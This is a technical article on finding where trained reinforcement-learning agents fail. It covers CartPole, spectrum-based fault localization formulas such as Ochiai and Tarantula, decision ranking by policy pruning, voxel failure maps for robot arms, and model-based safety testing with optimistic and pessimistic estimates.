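# Finding the States Where a Trained Agent Fails: Fault Localization, Mutation Testing, Coverage and Automated Search

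## What it means to locate an agent's failures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. Agents trained this way play games, control robots and drive simulated cars. An agent can do well on average and still fail in particular situations, which can't be identified from its average score. People who test agents therefore search for these failures and try to work out which of the agent's decisions caused them. They borrow heavily from software testing, where programmers have long had the similar problem of finding the line of code that makes a program give a wrong answer.

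### A cart and a pole

CartPole is the usual small example. A pole is freely hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. According to the Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Cart Pole*, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each of these four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent earns one point per step, and a run, called an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The record of an episode's states and actions is a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is usually a small neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs "left" or "right".

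CartPole is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. This makes faults easier to find, because a tester can copy any state from a failed episode, restart the simulator from it with a different policy, and see whether that policy does better.

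The standard starting range is easy for a good agent, so Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) widened it in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their cart could start up to 0.9 units from the centre and move at up to 0.3 in either direction, with the pole up to 3 degrees off vertical. Their agent failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests. They define a test input as the starting state alone, and the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action. If the environment is itself random, the tester must fix that randomness too. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as the starting state plus a key that determines every later random draw, so that the same policy always produces the same trajectory.

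An oracle then decides whether the episode passed. It is a function from trajectories to "pass" or "fail", and a failure is any trajectory it marks as "fail". For CartPole, the oracle only has to check whether the agent lasted 500 steps, but it is often harder to define. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround for cases where nobody can write down the right outcome, which is to state how the outcome should change when the input changes. For example, if gravity doubles, a landing spacecraft should use more thrust, and one that does not has a problem even if nobody knows the correct amount. The oracle also has to check for the kind of failure the tester cares about. A robot that hits somebody and then picks up a cup has still succeeded at its task, so an oracle that checks only the task would pass it. For this reason, *EAST* (2026), a test method for robots,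 separates ordinary task failures, such as never picking up the cup, from safety violations.

### Where, when and how often

Locating an agent's failures can mean several things. One is finding a failure region, a set of starting conditions from which the agent fails or probably will. Lin and colleagues found that such regions come in blocks, where the agent fails from many neighbouring starts, and also as isolated points surrounded by starts from which it succeeds. Only the blocks tend to lie where the task is hardest. An agent can succeed from a hard start and fail from an easier one, so testing only the hardest cases will miss some failures.

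Locating a failure can also mean finding the state in an episode where the agent chose wrongly. A map of the starting states that lead to failure is not enough to find that state, because episodes that start in the same region may go wrong at different states, and episodes that start in distant regions may go wrong at the same one.

Somebody about to use the agent mostly wants to know how often it will fail. Finding a failure region or a wrong decision isn't enough to tell them, because the failure rate also depends on how often each situation comes up in use. The rate of 226 in 100,000 holds for starts drawn evenly from the widened range, and it may be far lower for a cart that always starts near the centre. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating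 the probability of failure as separate tasks. A method can be excellent at one of these and useless for another. For example, a search can find 500 crashes in an afternoon even if crashes are rare in use.

### The crash comes late

Suppose the cart is moving fast to the right, near the end of the track. To slow it without dropping the pole, the agent must first push right a little, so that the pole leans left, and then push left. If too little track remains for this, every sequence of pushes ends with a fallen pole or a cart off the track. The oracle registers a failure when the cart's position passes 2.4, but the mistake was letting the cart build up speed, perhaps dozens of steps earlier.

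A failure can appear long after the decision that caused it. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto pointed out in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985) that a pole-balancing system receives no feedback until it fails, usually after a long sequence of decisions, which makes it hard to determine which decisions caused the failure. The same problem occurs in ordinary programs. In an online shop described in *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025), a customer adds an item to the cart, removes it, and gets a wrong error message at checkout. The defect is in the code for removing items, so examining only the checkout step would miss it.

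Some failures can't be avoided by any policy. If a pole-balancing task starts with the pole at 11 degrees and falling fast, no policy can keep it up. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, therefore counts a state against a policy only if some other policy would do better from that same state. When the outcome is a failure, testers call it an avoidable failure. This definition doesn't locate the mistake, because states before the mistake can also meet it. If a car accelerates into a wall, the failure was also avoidable 27 steps earlier, when the car was turning a corner correctly.

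*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example, defines a fault as a decision taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from it with certainty, and unsafe if none can. ("Fault" more broadly means the defect in the policy or its training behind such decisions.) Any episode that starts in a safe state and ends in a crash must cross from safe to unsafe somewhere, so it contains at least one such decision. In the paper's experiments, the search found a fault in 86% of the failing runs it examined, and there was almost always just one.

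That guarantee covers crashes but not failures to reach a goal. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example that amounts to two rooms, each with an exit and a connecting door to the other room. Going through the connecting door is harmless in either room, since the next room also has an exit. But a policy that always goes through it never gets out, even though no single decision is at fault.

Proving a state safe or unsafe takes a model of the environment. Without one, testers rely on a substitute policy. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind a simulated collision by a driver's reaction time,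 then either retune the driving software or hand the car to a collision-avoiding agent. If the substitute succeeds, the original failure was avoidable. If it also fails, the original failure may still have been avoidable, because the substitute may not be good enough or the rewind may have been too short to reach the mistake.

### Three ideas from software testing

The following program should return the largest of three numbers a, b and c. Line 5 is wrong.

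```
1  m = a
2  if b > m:
3      m = b
4  if c > m:
5      m = b        (should be m = c)
6  return m
```

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the lines of a program by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. In one set of four tests, the inputs (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) pass, while (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) fail. Line 5 runs in both failing tests and neither passing test, line 3 runs in one of each, and the remaining lines run in all four, so line 5 ranks first. Real programs give less clear results. *Lecture 10* (Park, 2024), a set of course notes, includes a case with 100 tests in which a statement runs in 15 of the 20 failing tests (75%) and 40 of the 80 passing ones (50%), which makes it mildly suspicious. Researchers have proposed more than 30 formulas for turning such counts into a suspiciousness score.

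Mutation testing scores a set of tests by how well they detect small, deliberate changes to a program. Once line 5 is repaired, we make copies of the program, called mutants, with one such change in each. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's answer differs from the repaired program's. For example, a mutant with line 4 changed to "if c > a" still gives the right answer on the tests (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3), so it survives and exposes a gap in the tests. Adding (1, 3, 2) kills it, because the mutant returns 2. No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original program, such as one with "b >= m" in line 2. Somebody has to recognise these mutants and leave them out of the score.

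Coverage measures how much of the program the tests run. The test (3, 1, 2) alone runs four of the six lines. The test (1, 2, 3) alone runs all six, which is full line coverage, but the mutant with "c > a" still passes it. Low coverage is therefore a good sign that the tests are missing something, but high coverage is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### What stands in for a line of code

A neural network has no lines of code that run in some episodes and not in others. One of the agents Kang and colleagues tested, which drives an underpowered car out of a valley, uses all of its roughly 134,000 weights to choose every action. Counting how many failing episodes each weight took part in would therefore give the same number for every weight.

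Most methods adapted from software testing therefore treat a state, or a state and the action taken there, as the equivalent of a line of code. An episode "runs" a state by passing through it. CartPole's four state variables are continuous, so the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state, and counting visits to exact states is useless because nearly every count would be one. Testers need a state abstraction, which groups similar states and counts them as one. Selfridge and colleagues already used one for learning, dividing each of the four variables into a few bands to give 162 regions. A tester can then count how many failing and passing episodes visited each region, and measure coverage as the share of regions visited. In mutation testing, the mutant is a copy of the agent with altered weights or training.

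Grouping states into regions works poorly if the regions are so coarse that they mix good and bad decisions, or so fine that each has too few visits for a useful count. A worse problem, whatever the grid, is that a simple count can give the highest rank to states the agent reaches only after its mistake. Every episode that ends with a fallen pole passes through states where the pole is at 11 degrees and falling, and hardly any successful episode does. Those states will therefore top the list, even though the agent made its mistake much earlier.

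### The price of testing at random

The simplest way to find failures is to run the agent from random starting states until a run fails. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first failure comes on run k is (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, and the average wait is 1/p runs. Lin and colleagues' CartPole agent failed in 226 of 100,000 runs, which gives an expected wait of about 442 runs. When they repeated random testing 20 times, the first failure took 491.5 runs on average. An average of 20 such waits has a standard error of about 100 runs, so the two figures are consistent.

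For a better agent, with p = 1 in 100,000, the first failure takes an average of 100,000 runs to appear, but a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in that many runs. The tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same arithmetic lets us bound the failure rate of an agent that has passed n runs in a row. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100,000 clean runs, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass them all only one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. These bounds assume that the starting states come up as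 often as they would in use and that nobody retrains the agent in the meantime, since the count must restart after retraining. Some methods estimate very small rates with fewer runs, but they have to steer the runs toward failures and then correct the estimate for the steering.

Whether random testing is practical depends on how often the agent fails and how fast the simulator runs. The three agents that Kang and colleagues tested had failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, so random testing should find a first failure within about 90, 60 and 14 runs on average, and a more sophisticated search is unnecessary. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, finding one failure takes 100,000 runs on average. Judging by the times that Lin and colleagues report, that many runs would take under an hour in CartPole and nearly nine hours with a simulated humanoid robot. In a driving simulator that needs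 a minute per run, they would take 69 days on one machine. Ranking states by how often they appear in failing episodes requires many failures, and collecting 50 by random testing would take about five million runs.

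## Ranking states by how often they appear in failed runs

Spectrum-based fault localization, applied to an agent, starts from four counts for every state, or for every group of states if the tester uses an abstraction:

- VF, the number of failing episodes that visited the state
- VP, the number of passing episodes that visited it
- NF, the number of failing episodes that did not visit it
- NP, the number of passing episodes that did not visit it

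An episode that passes through a state ten times still counts once. A formula then turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. Two common ones are Tarantula and Ochiai, which dates from a 1957 study of Japanese flatfish:

```
Ochiai    = VF / √((VF + NF) × (VF + VP))

Tarantula = (VF / (VF + NF)) / (VF / (VF + NF) + VP / (VP + NP))
```

Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 episodes, and three of its states have these records:

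| State | Failing episodes that visited it (of 20) | Passing episodes that visited it (of 80) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 22 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

State A has an Ochiai score of 18 / √(20 × 40) = 0.64. Its Tarantula score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.275) = 0.77, because 90% of failing episodes and 27.5% of passing ones visited A.

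Ochiai ranks A first and Tarantula ranks C first. Ochiai is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of failed episodes that visited the state, and the share of episodes visiting the state that failed. These are 90% and 45% for A, 100% and 21% for B, and 20% and 100% for C, so only A is reasonably high on both. Tarantula ranks states in the same order as the second fraction alone. Any state that no passing episode visited scores 1.0, even if only one failing episode visited it.

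Which ranking is better depends on what the tester wants. C can't explain most of the failures, because 16 of the 20 failed episodes never visited it, but it may well be the most dangerous of the three states. Ochiai also has a weakness, because it ranks B slightly above C. Nearly every episode visits B, whether it passes or fails, so B may just be a common starting position.

### A planted fault in CartPole

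Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to trained agents with a method they call SBFL4RL. It has four steps:

1. Run the agent for 100 episodes from random starting states and record the trajectories.
2. Divide one state variable into 20 bands and note which bands each episode visited. In CartPole the variable was the pole's angle, in bands about 0.022 radians (1.3 degrees) wide. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, it was the horizontal position.
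3. Add up each episode's rewards to get its return, and split the episodes at the median. The lower half count as failures.
4. Score every band with a formula called Ochiai2 and sort.

Ochiai2 multiplies Ochiai by a matching term for the passing episodes that stayed away from the state:

```
Ochiai2 = Ochiai × NP / √((NP + NF) × (NP + VP))
```

In the example above, it gives A 0.53, C 0.41 and B 0.11. B drops to last place because only five of the 80 passing episodes avoided it.

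The median split labels about half the episodes as failures, however good or bad the agent is. The tester therefore needs no oracle and never runs short of failures. But a high score means only that a band is associated with below-median episodes. If the agent almost never drops the pole, the lower half may consist of episodes in which nothing went wrong.

To check the method, Morán and colleagues planted a fault by changing the reward in the ninth band to −25, so that the agent would learn to avoid it. In CartPole this band runs from −0.022 to 0 radians, right beside the vertical, where a good agent would keep the pole. They trained 30 agents on each task with the faulty reward and ranked the bands separately for each agent. The ninth band ranked at or near the top in both tasks.

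The paper's figure also shows the eighth and tenth bands ranking high, although the reward there was correct. The pole moves continuously, so an episode that enters the ninth band usually passes through one of its neighbours too, and the three bands end up with similar counts. The ranking therefore locates the fault only to a group of adjacent bands. The paper treats the neighbouring bands as fault-free, but it is less clear that the agent's decisions there were sound, because an agent that has learned to avoid the ninth band has to steer away from it in the bands next to it.

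In the paper's CartPole example, the returns run from 10 down to −68. CartPole's normal rewards can't add up to a negative number, so these returns must include the planted penalty. An episode lost 25 points for each step in the ninth band, which alone could put it in the lower half of returns. The experiment is a fair test for a reward bug that nobody has noticed, since the tester's own returns would contain the same bug. It doesn't show whether the method would find a region where the agent had too little practice, or a bad decision whose effects appear 30 steps later, because in those cases the states responsible carry no penalty. The tester also has to choose the right variable to divide into bands. Bands of pole angle would be little help with an agent that fails when the cart is moving too fast.

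### Which decisions matter

Pouget, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, used the same formulas for a different purpose, to find the states in which the policy's choice of action makes a difference. To do this, they interfered with the policy. The tester picks a simple default action that needs no intelligence. In most of their experiments it was "repeat the previous action". For a car it might be "keep driving straight ahead".

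Each time the agent reaches a new state during an episode, the program decides at random whether to replace the policy's action with the default. The probability of replacement is 20% in most environments and 40% in CartPole. The program keeps the same choice if the agent returns to that state later in the episode. It then marks the episode as passed or failed. A CartPole episode passed if the pole stayed up for all 200 steps of the version used. After 5,000 episodes (1,000 for most of the Atari video games), the program has a record of how often episodes passed when the policy acted in each state and how often they passed when the default was used there. Episodes that never reached a state don't count towards its score.

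An agent with a fifth or more of its decisions overwritten fails often, so the tester doesn't have to wait for a good agent to fail. The tester can also adjust the replacement rate and the pass mark until passes and failures are roughly balanced.

The paper's labels for the counts would rank the most important decisions last. It describes a state as "executed" when the policy's own action was taken and "not executed" when the default was. Suppose 100 episodes reach some state. The policy acts in 60 of them, of which 10 fail, and the default action replaces it in 40, of which 36 fail. The decision in this state clearly matters, yet under these labels Tarantula gives it 0.19, while a state where the choice makes no difference gets 0.50. If we count the default action as "executed" instead, the state scores 0.91. The appendix does not resolve the discrepancy, but Pouget and colleagues report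 that Tarantula was among their best formulas on CartPole, which would be very odd if it had ranked the states backwards. The scores below therefore count "default action taken" as "executed".

To judge a ranking, they built pruned policies, which use the original policy's action in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, restoring the original actions in a small share of the states should recover most of the reward. In CartPole, restoring them in 31% of the states recovered 90% of the reward. When the states were ranked randomly, it took 65% of them to recover the same amount.

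In Atlantis, an Atari shooting game, 50% of the states were enough, which also sounds like a big simplification. But the agent spends nearly all its time in those states, and the original policy was still choosing the action in 99% of steps. Almost nothing had been pruned. Counting states and counting steps can give quite different impressions, as the figures for recovering half of the original performance show:

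| Environment | States restored, ranked order | States restored, random order | Steps using the policy, ranked order | Steps using the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6% | 46% | 13% | 47% |
| Krull | 19% | 64% | 20% | 57% |
| Pong | 10% | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 20% | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| BattleZone | 30% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 90% | 95% | 84% |

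The ranking's results in CartPole and Krull look impressive whether we count states or steps. In BattleZone, the ranking needs fewer states than random order but far more steps. The comparison also somewhat favors the ranking, because Pouget and colleagues tried four formulas and reported the best one at every point, but made no such selection for the random order.

Six Atari games have no result at the 90% level because no pruned policy reached it. At the 50% level, only Alien and Boxing still had none. The explanation given for Boxing is that 75% of the states the pruned policy visited had not appeared while the program was building the ranking. The pruned policy used the default action in all of them, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. So a missing result may mean that 1,000 episodes were too few for a game with so many distinct screens, rather than that the ranking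 was bad.

A state's importance also depends on the default action. When the default changed from "repeat the previous action" to "take a random action", the share of CartPole states needed to recover half the reward rose from 6% to 37%, even though the trained policy and the task stayed the same.

### Suspicion and importance

SBFL4RL ranks states by suspicion, which is how closely visits to a state are associated with bad episodes, while *Ranking Policy Decisions* ranks them by importance, which is how much worse the agent does when the default replaces the policy's choice there.

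A state's suspiciousness is different from the importance of the decision made there. When a pole leans 8 degrees, the decision is very important because the wrong push would drop the pole, but the state isn't suspicious because a good agent always makes the right push. A pole at 11 degrees and falling fast is highly suspicious, but the decision there has no importance because neither push can save the pole.

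In one CartPole experiment, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget and colleagues) compared a good policy, which averaged the maximum of 200 points, with one whose training was stopped early, which averaged 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the states that Tarantula ranked in the top 10% by importance. The weak policy had apparently learned the important decisions first, and much of the difference between the policies was in lower-ranked states. Someone looking for the weak policy's faults in the top-ranked states would mostly have found good decisions.

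Ochiai can give a state a high score because episodes that reach it usually fail, even if it makes no difference whether the policy or the default acts there. Suppose 100 episodes reach a state and 90 of them fail, at the same rate whether the policy or the default acted. If the default acted in 40 episodes, 36 of those fail, and the Ochiai score is 36 / √(90 × 40) = 0.60. For a second state where only 10 of the 100 episodes fail, again at the same rate under both, the score is 4 / √(10 × 40) = 0.20. Tarantula gives both states 0.50. Pouget and colleagues show that Ochiai scores in CartPole are highest when the pole is close to falling, and they take this to mean that the policy's decisions matter most there. That is plausible, but the scores may be high partly because episodes that reach those states tend to fail.

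To find a fault, the tester needs to know whether some other action would have done better than the policy's. The counts from the default-action experiment compare the policy's action with only one alternative, the default. If Tarantula gives a state a score much less than 0.50, episodes went better when the default replaced the policy, which is good evidence of a bad decision. The labelling that the paper describes would rank exactly these states first, so it would make a reasonable fault finder. But if the policy goes straight on where it should have turned left, and the default is also to go straight on, the counts won't reveal the mistake. With a model of the environment, a tester can compare the policy's action with all the others and compute its importance directly.

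### Correlation is not cause

The standard objection to spectrum-based methods is that they only find correlations. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection for ordinary programs, calling such rankings "fundamentally associational" when the programmer wants to know what caused the failure. The objection is correct for a ranking based on visits alone, like SBFL4RL's, because anything that tends to occur alongside the real cause also scores high.

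This objection is much weaker against the default-action method, where a random draw on arrival in a state determines whether the policy or the default acts. Among the episodes that reach the state, those with the default and those without should therefore be alike on average in every other respect, as in a randomized medical trial, so a difference in failure rates is an effect of the replacement. However, other decisions are being overwritten in the same episode, so the method measures how much a decision matters to an agent that keeps making random mistakes elsewhere. A decision that leaves a wide safety margin might matter a lot to such an agent and hardly at all to the original.

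McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the formulas with a direct estimate of causal effect. For the action a that the policy takes in state s at some step, they define

```
C(s, a) = V(policy throughout)
          − average of V(policy, except for a random action at this step)
```

where V is the expected return from the start of the episode. The rest of the policy stays intact, which removes the problem of the damaged agent. They compared this with the spectrum-based ranking in 20 MiniGrid environments, in which an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. Again they restored decisions from the top of each list and watched how quickly the reward came back.

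The two rankings did about equally well, and McNamee and Chockler acknowledge that theirs brought no overall improvement. They argue that it is still more direct and easier to interpret. They are right about the second point, since "this decision is worth 0.3 points" means more than "this decision has an Ochiai score of 0.6". We would also expect similar performance if the default-action method was already measuring something close to a causal effect. These experiments were preliminary and used small grids, so a difference could still appear in harder tasks.

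Changing a single decision can also miss a cause. Suppose an agent's route passes two lava squares, and it would step into either one. Correcting only the first mistake means it dies at the second square, and correcting only the second means it still dies at the first, so neither mistake matters by any measure that changes one decision at a time. For programs, Navaratnarajah and colleagues look for the smallest set of changes that alters the outcome, and give each member a responsibility of one divided by the set's size. Each lava mistake would get one half. Searching every set is impossible, since n elements have 2^n of them, so their tool samples or searches step by step. On a standard collection of real Java bugs, it ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than the best competing tools that work by altering the program. They have not tried it on trained agents.

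*Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) presents a related method for agents. It ranks groups of states because Levin and Chockler doubt that single states are often important in a complex environment. They generate episodes that succeed even though the default replaces most of the policy's decisions, and episodes that fail even though it replaces only a few. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding quantities that vary together, to find the groups of states that matter jointly.

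In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, restoring whole groups recovered the reward with fewer states than the spectrum-based ranking needed. In Krull, one version of the grouping also beat ranking states by how often the agent visits them. Levin and Chockler conclude that some states in Krull matter a great deal together, though they are neither common nor individually important. They report mixed results in other games and recommend trying several methods on any given policy.

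### A map of where a robot arm fails

Since 2025, researchers have applied spectrum-based ranking to much larger systems, including teams of language-model agents in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025). *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) is the biggest test on robot policies and covers four vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that use camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" to control a robot arm.

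Kanwal and colleagues divided the space around the robot into small cubes called voxels and recorded which ones the tip of the arm passed through in 96,000 simulated attempts to pick something up. They computed a suspiciousness score for each voxel with 34 formulas. To test the map, they scored each new run by the rank of the most suspicious voxel it had visited and checked whether failed runs scored higher than successful ones. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map.

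The Harmonic Mean formula did best, with 0.704, and Tarantula reached 0.655. Ochiai scored 0.471, slightly worse than guessing, although it is among the most popular formulas for programs. State B in the earlier example suggests why. About 63% of the runs failed, so a voxel that every run crosses, such as one near the arm's resting position, gets an Ochiai score of √0.63, or 0.79. A voxel visited by a fifth of the failed runs and no successful ones gets only √0.2, or 0.45. The voxels that every run visits therefore rank highest, so every run gets nearly the same score.

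The best formula also depends on the size of the voxels, so a tester who tried only one size could choose the wrong one. With the standard width of 0.02 units, Harmonic Mean came first for all four models. With voxels of 0.05 units, Tarantula came first for three models and a very close second for the other, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.76. With voxels of 0.01 units, Tarantula's AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Harmonic Mean's average AUC barely changed, staying between 0.69 and 0.70.

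Tarantula probably collapses on the fine grid because many states there resemble state C, with few visits and a perfect failure record. The finest grid had more than 30,000 visited voxels, many of them visited only a few times. If an agent fails in 20 of 100 episodes, a harmless state visited in one episode has a 20% chance of a perfect failure record, and Tarantula will then give it the top score. A harmless state with four visits has only about a 1 in 800 chance of matching C's four failures. Such a record is decent evidence about a state chosen in advance. But among 10,000 harmless states with four visits each, we should expect about 12 such records, and a ranking puts all of those states first.

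More data helps, but slowly. As Kanwal and colleagues increased the number of runs used to build the map from 10 to 200, the AUC of Harmonic Mean rose from about 0.55 to 0.65. Coarser groups also help, but they can merge states that should be kept apart. The CartPole abstraction in *Ranking Policy Decisions* rounds each of the four state variables and drops its sign, so a pole that leans right and is falling further right counts as the same state as one that leans right and is swinging back up. No formula can then distinguish the falling pole from the recovering one. A better abstraction can make a method work that seemed to have failed. In an early version of the experiments, the pruned policies for the game Breakout never recovered 90% of the reward when the states were shrunken screen images. When the states were just the positions of the ball and the paddle, the pruned policies reached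 90% with the original policy choosing only 51% of the actions.

A voxel can be suspicious without causing the failure. Kanwal and colleagues point out that it may be where the gripper misses the object, where an earlier mistake becomes visible, or where the robot is trying to recover. Because the arm goes where the object is, a suspicious voxel may also just mark an object position that the model handles poorly, and the arm's path through it may be irrelevant.

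Results on a second task fit this reading. When the same maps were used to predict failures at moving one object next to another, the AUC of Harmonic Mean fell from 0.704 to 0.572, and to 0.511 for one of the four models. A simple measure of how far the arm strayed from the ideal path did better than the map on both tasks, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.871, but it requires knowing where the object and the goal are. The map doesn't require this, and a developer can use it to find the parts of a recording worth watching, but it has to be rebuilt for each model and each task.

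## Using a model of the environment to tell bad decisions from hopeless states

A tester who knows the environment's transition rule can distinguish a state where the agent made a mistake from one where a crash was already unavoidable, which counting visits can't do. The tester calculates how safe the agent could still be after each available action. If a safe action exists and the agent picks a dangerous one, the agent has made a mistake. If every action leads to a crash, the state is hopeless and the agent's choice there doesn't matter.

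*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) builds a testing method on this calculation. Like *Ranking Policy Decisions*, it ranks states by how much the decision there matters, but it computes this importance from a model of the environment instead of estimating it from thousands of disturbed episodes.

### The best and worst that can still happen

The method needs a Markov decision process that models the environment, the policy under test, and a safety objective such as "avoid the lava with probability at least 0.9". For every state s, a program computes two numbers:

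```
optimistic estimate    e_opt(s) = the highest probability of staying safe
                                  from s that any policy achieves
pessimistic estimate   e_pes(s) = the lowest such probability
```

"Any policy" here means any policy that fits what the program has learned about the agent so far. At the start, the program has learned nothing, so this includes every possible policy.

The program gets both numbers by working backwards from the unsafe states. It repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, assuming the best action for the optimistic estimate and the worst for the pessimistic one. The same calculation gives a value for each action a, and from these a rank for the state:

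```
e_opt(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of  T(s′ | s, a) × e_opt(s′)

rank(s)     = highest e_opt(s, a) − lowest e_opt(s, a)
```

A state's rank is the largest difference that one decision there can make to the agent's safety if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. The rank is 0 for a CartPole state where neither push can save the pole.

The program then runs a loop:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
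2. Mark a state safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold, and unsafe if its optimistic estimate is below the threshold.
3. Stop if the two estimates are nearly equal in every state.
4. Otherwise, rank the states and query the policy in the top few, which means feeding it each state and noting the action it picks.
5. Delete the actions it did not pick from the model, and go back to step 1.

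### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and two states, X and Y, have two actions each. For simplicity, suppose also that after one of these actions is taken, the outcome depends only on the wind and not on later decisions.

| State | Safety after action 1 | Safety after action 2 | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
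| Y | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Y is safe without a query, because even its worse action is above 0.9. X is undecided and has the higher rank, so the program queries the policy there first. If the policy picks action 1, both estimates for X become 0.99 and X is safe. If it picks action 2, both become 0.60 and X is unsafe.

When later decisions do matter, a bad answer from the policy still settles X, but a good one may not. If the policy chooses action 2, the optimistic estimate is 0.60, and no later decision can raise it. If it chooses action 1, the optimistic estimate is still 0.99, but the pessimistic estimate may stay low until the program has queried the policy in some of the states that follow.

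When the policy picks a bad action, the ranks of earlier states also change. Suppose one action in an earlier state W leads to X and another gives a 0.98 chance of staying safe. Before the program queries the policy in X, the action leading there is given a 0.99 chance, so W has a rank of 0.01. Once the policy has picked action 2 in X, that chance falls to 0.60 and the rank of W rises to 0.38, so the program will now query W. The unsafe region grows backwards from the hazard in this way until it reaches states where the policy avoids the danger.

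A state is hopeless if its optimistic estimate is below the threshold before any query, because no policy can meet the objective from there. If the estimate drops below the threshold only after some queries, the policy's decisions are the cause. The tester can find the mistake itself by looking back at the original estimates. Action 2 in X was worth 0.60 from the start, whereas taking the road from W to X was reasonable and became dangerous only because of what this policy does in X.

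The choice of tests that Pranger and colleagues call optimal is optimal only in a narrow sense. States are ranked by how much a decision could matter, regardless of how often the agent faces it, so a state the agent never reaches can rank above one it passes through in every episode.

### Why the pessimistic estimate is a proof

The pessimistic estimate is the minimum probability of staying safe over all policies that fit the answers so far. The policy under test is one of them, so its probability can't be lower. If the estimate is at least 0.9, the state is safe, even if the program has queried the policy in only a few states. Each answer rules out some policies, so the pessimistic estimate can only rise and the optimistic one can only fall. In the worst case, the program queries every state, only one policy is left, and the two estimates are equal.

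This proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a real drone if the real wind is stronger than the modelled wind. The policy also has to be deterministic, because a single answer doesn't show what a policy that chooses its actions at random will do.

For very large state spaces, Pranger and colleagues group similar high-ranked states into clusters and run the agent from only a fifth of the states in each cluster. If any test fails, the program marks the whole cluster unsafe. If none fails, it marks the whole cluster safe, so a safe verdict is no longer proven. In a cluster of 25 states with one bad state, testing five at random misses the bad one 80% of the time. Even with five bad states, the tests miss them all 29% of the time. The program then treats the cluster as safe when it computes the estimates for other states, so a wrong verdict can make those estimates wrong too.

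### From a small grid to a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One uses the same model but queries the policy in random states. The other uses no model and runs the agent from random states.

| Task | States | Ranked queries | Random queries, same model | Random runs, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with lava | 196 | 33 queries, 12 seconds | nearly every state, 26 seconds | a small number of unsafe states |
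| Streets of Barcelona | 426 | 15 queries per round, 25 seconds | 37 seconds | 13 failing states from 2,000 queries |
| Drone in wind | 25,517 | 500 queries per round, 269 to 2,422 seconds | 1,793 to 4,016 seconds | 613 and 1,120 failed tests from 50,000 queries, at the two highest wind levels |

In the grid, slippery tiles surround the lava, and the objective is to avoid the lava with certainty. The 33 queries were enough to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. This agent had always started training from the same place. A second agent, trained from random starting states, passed after a single round in every state where safety was possible.

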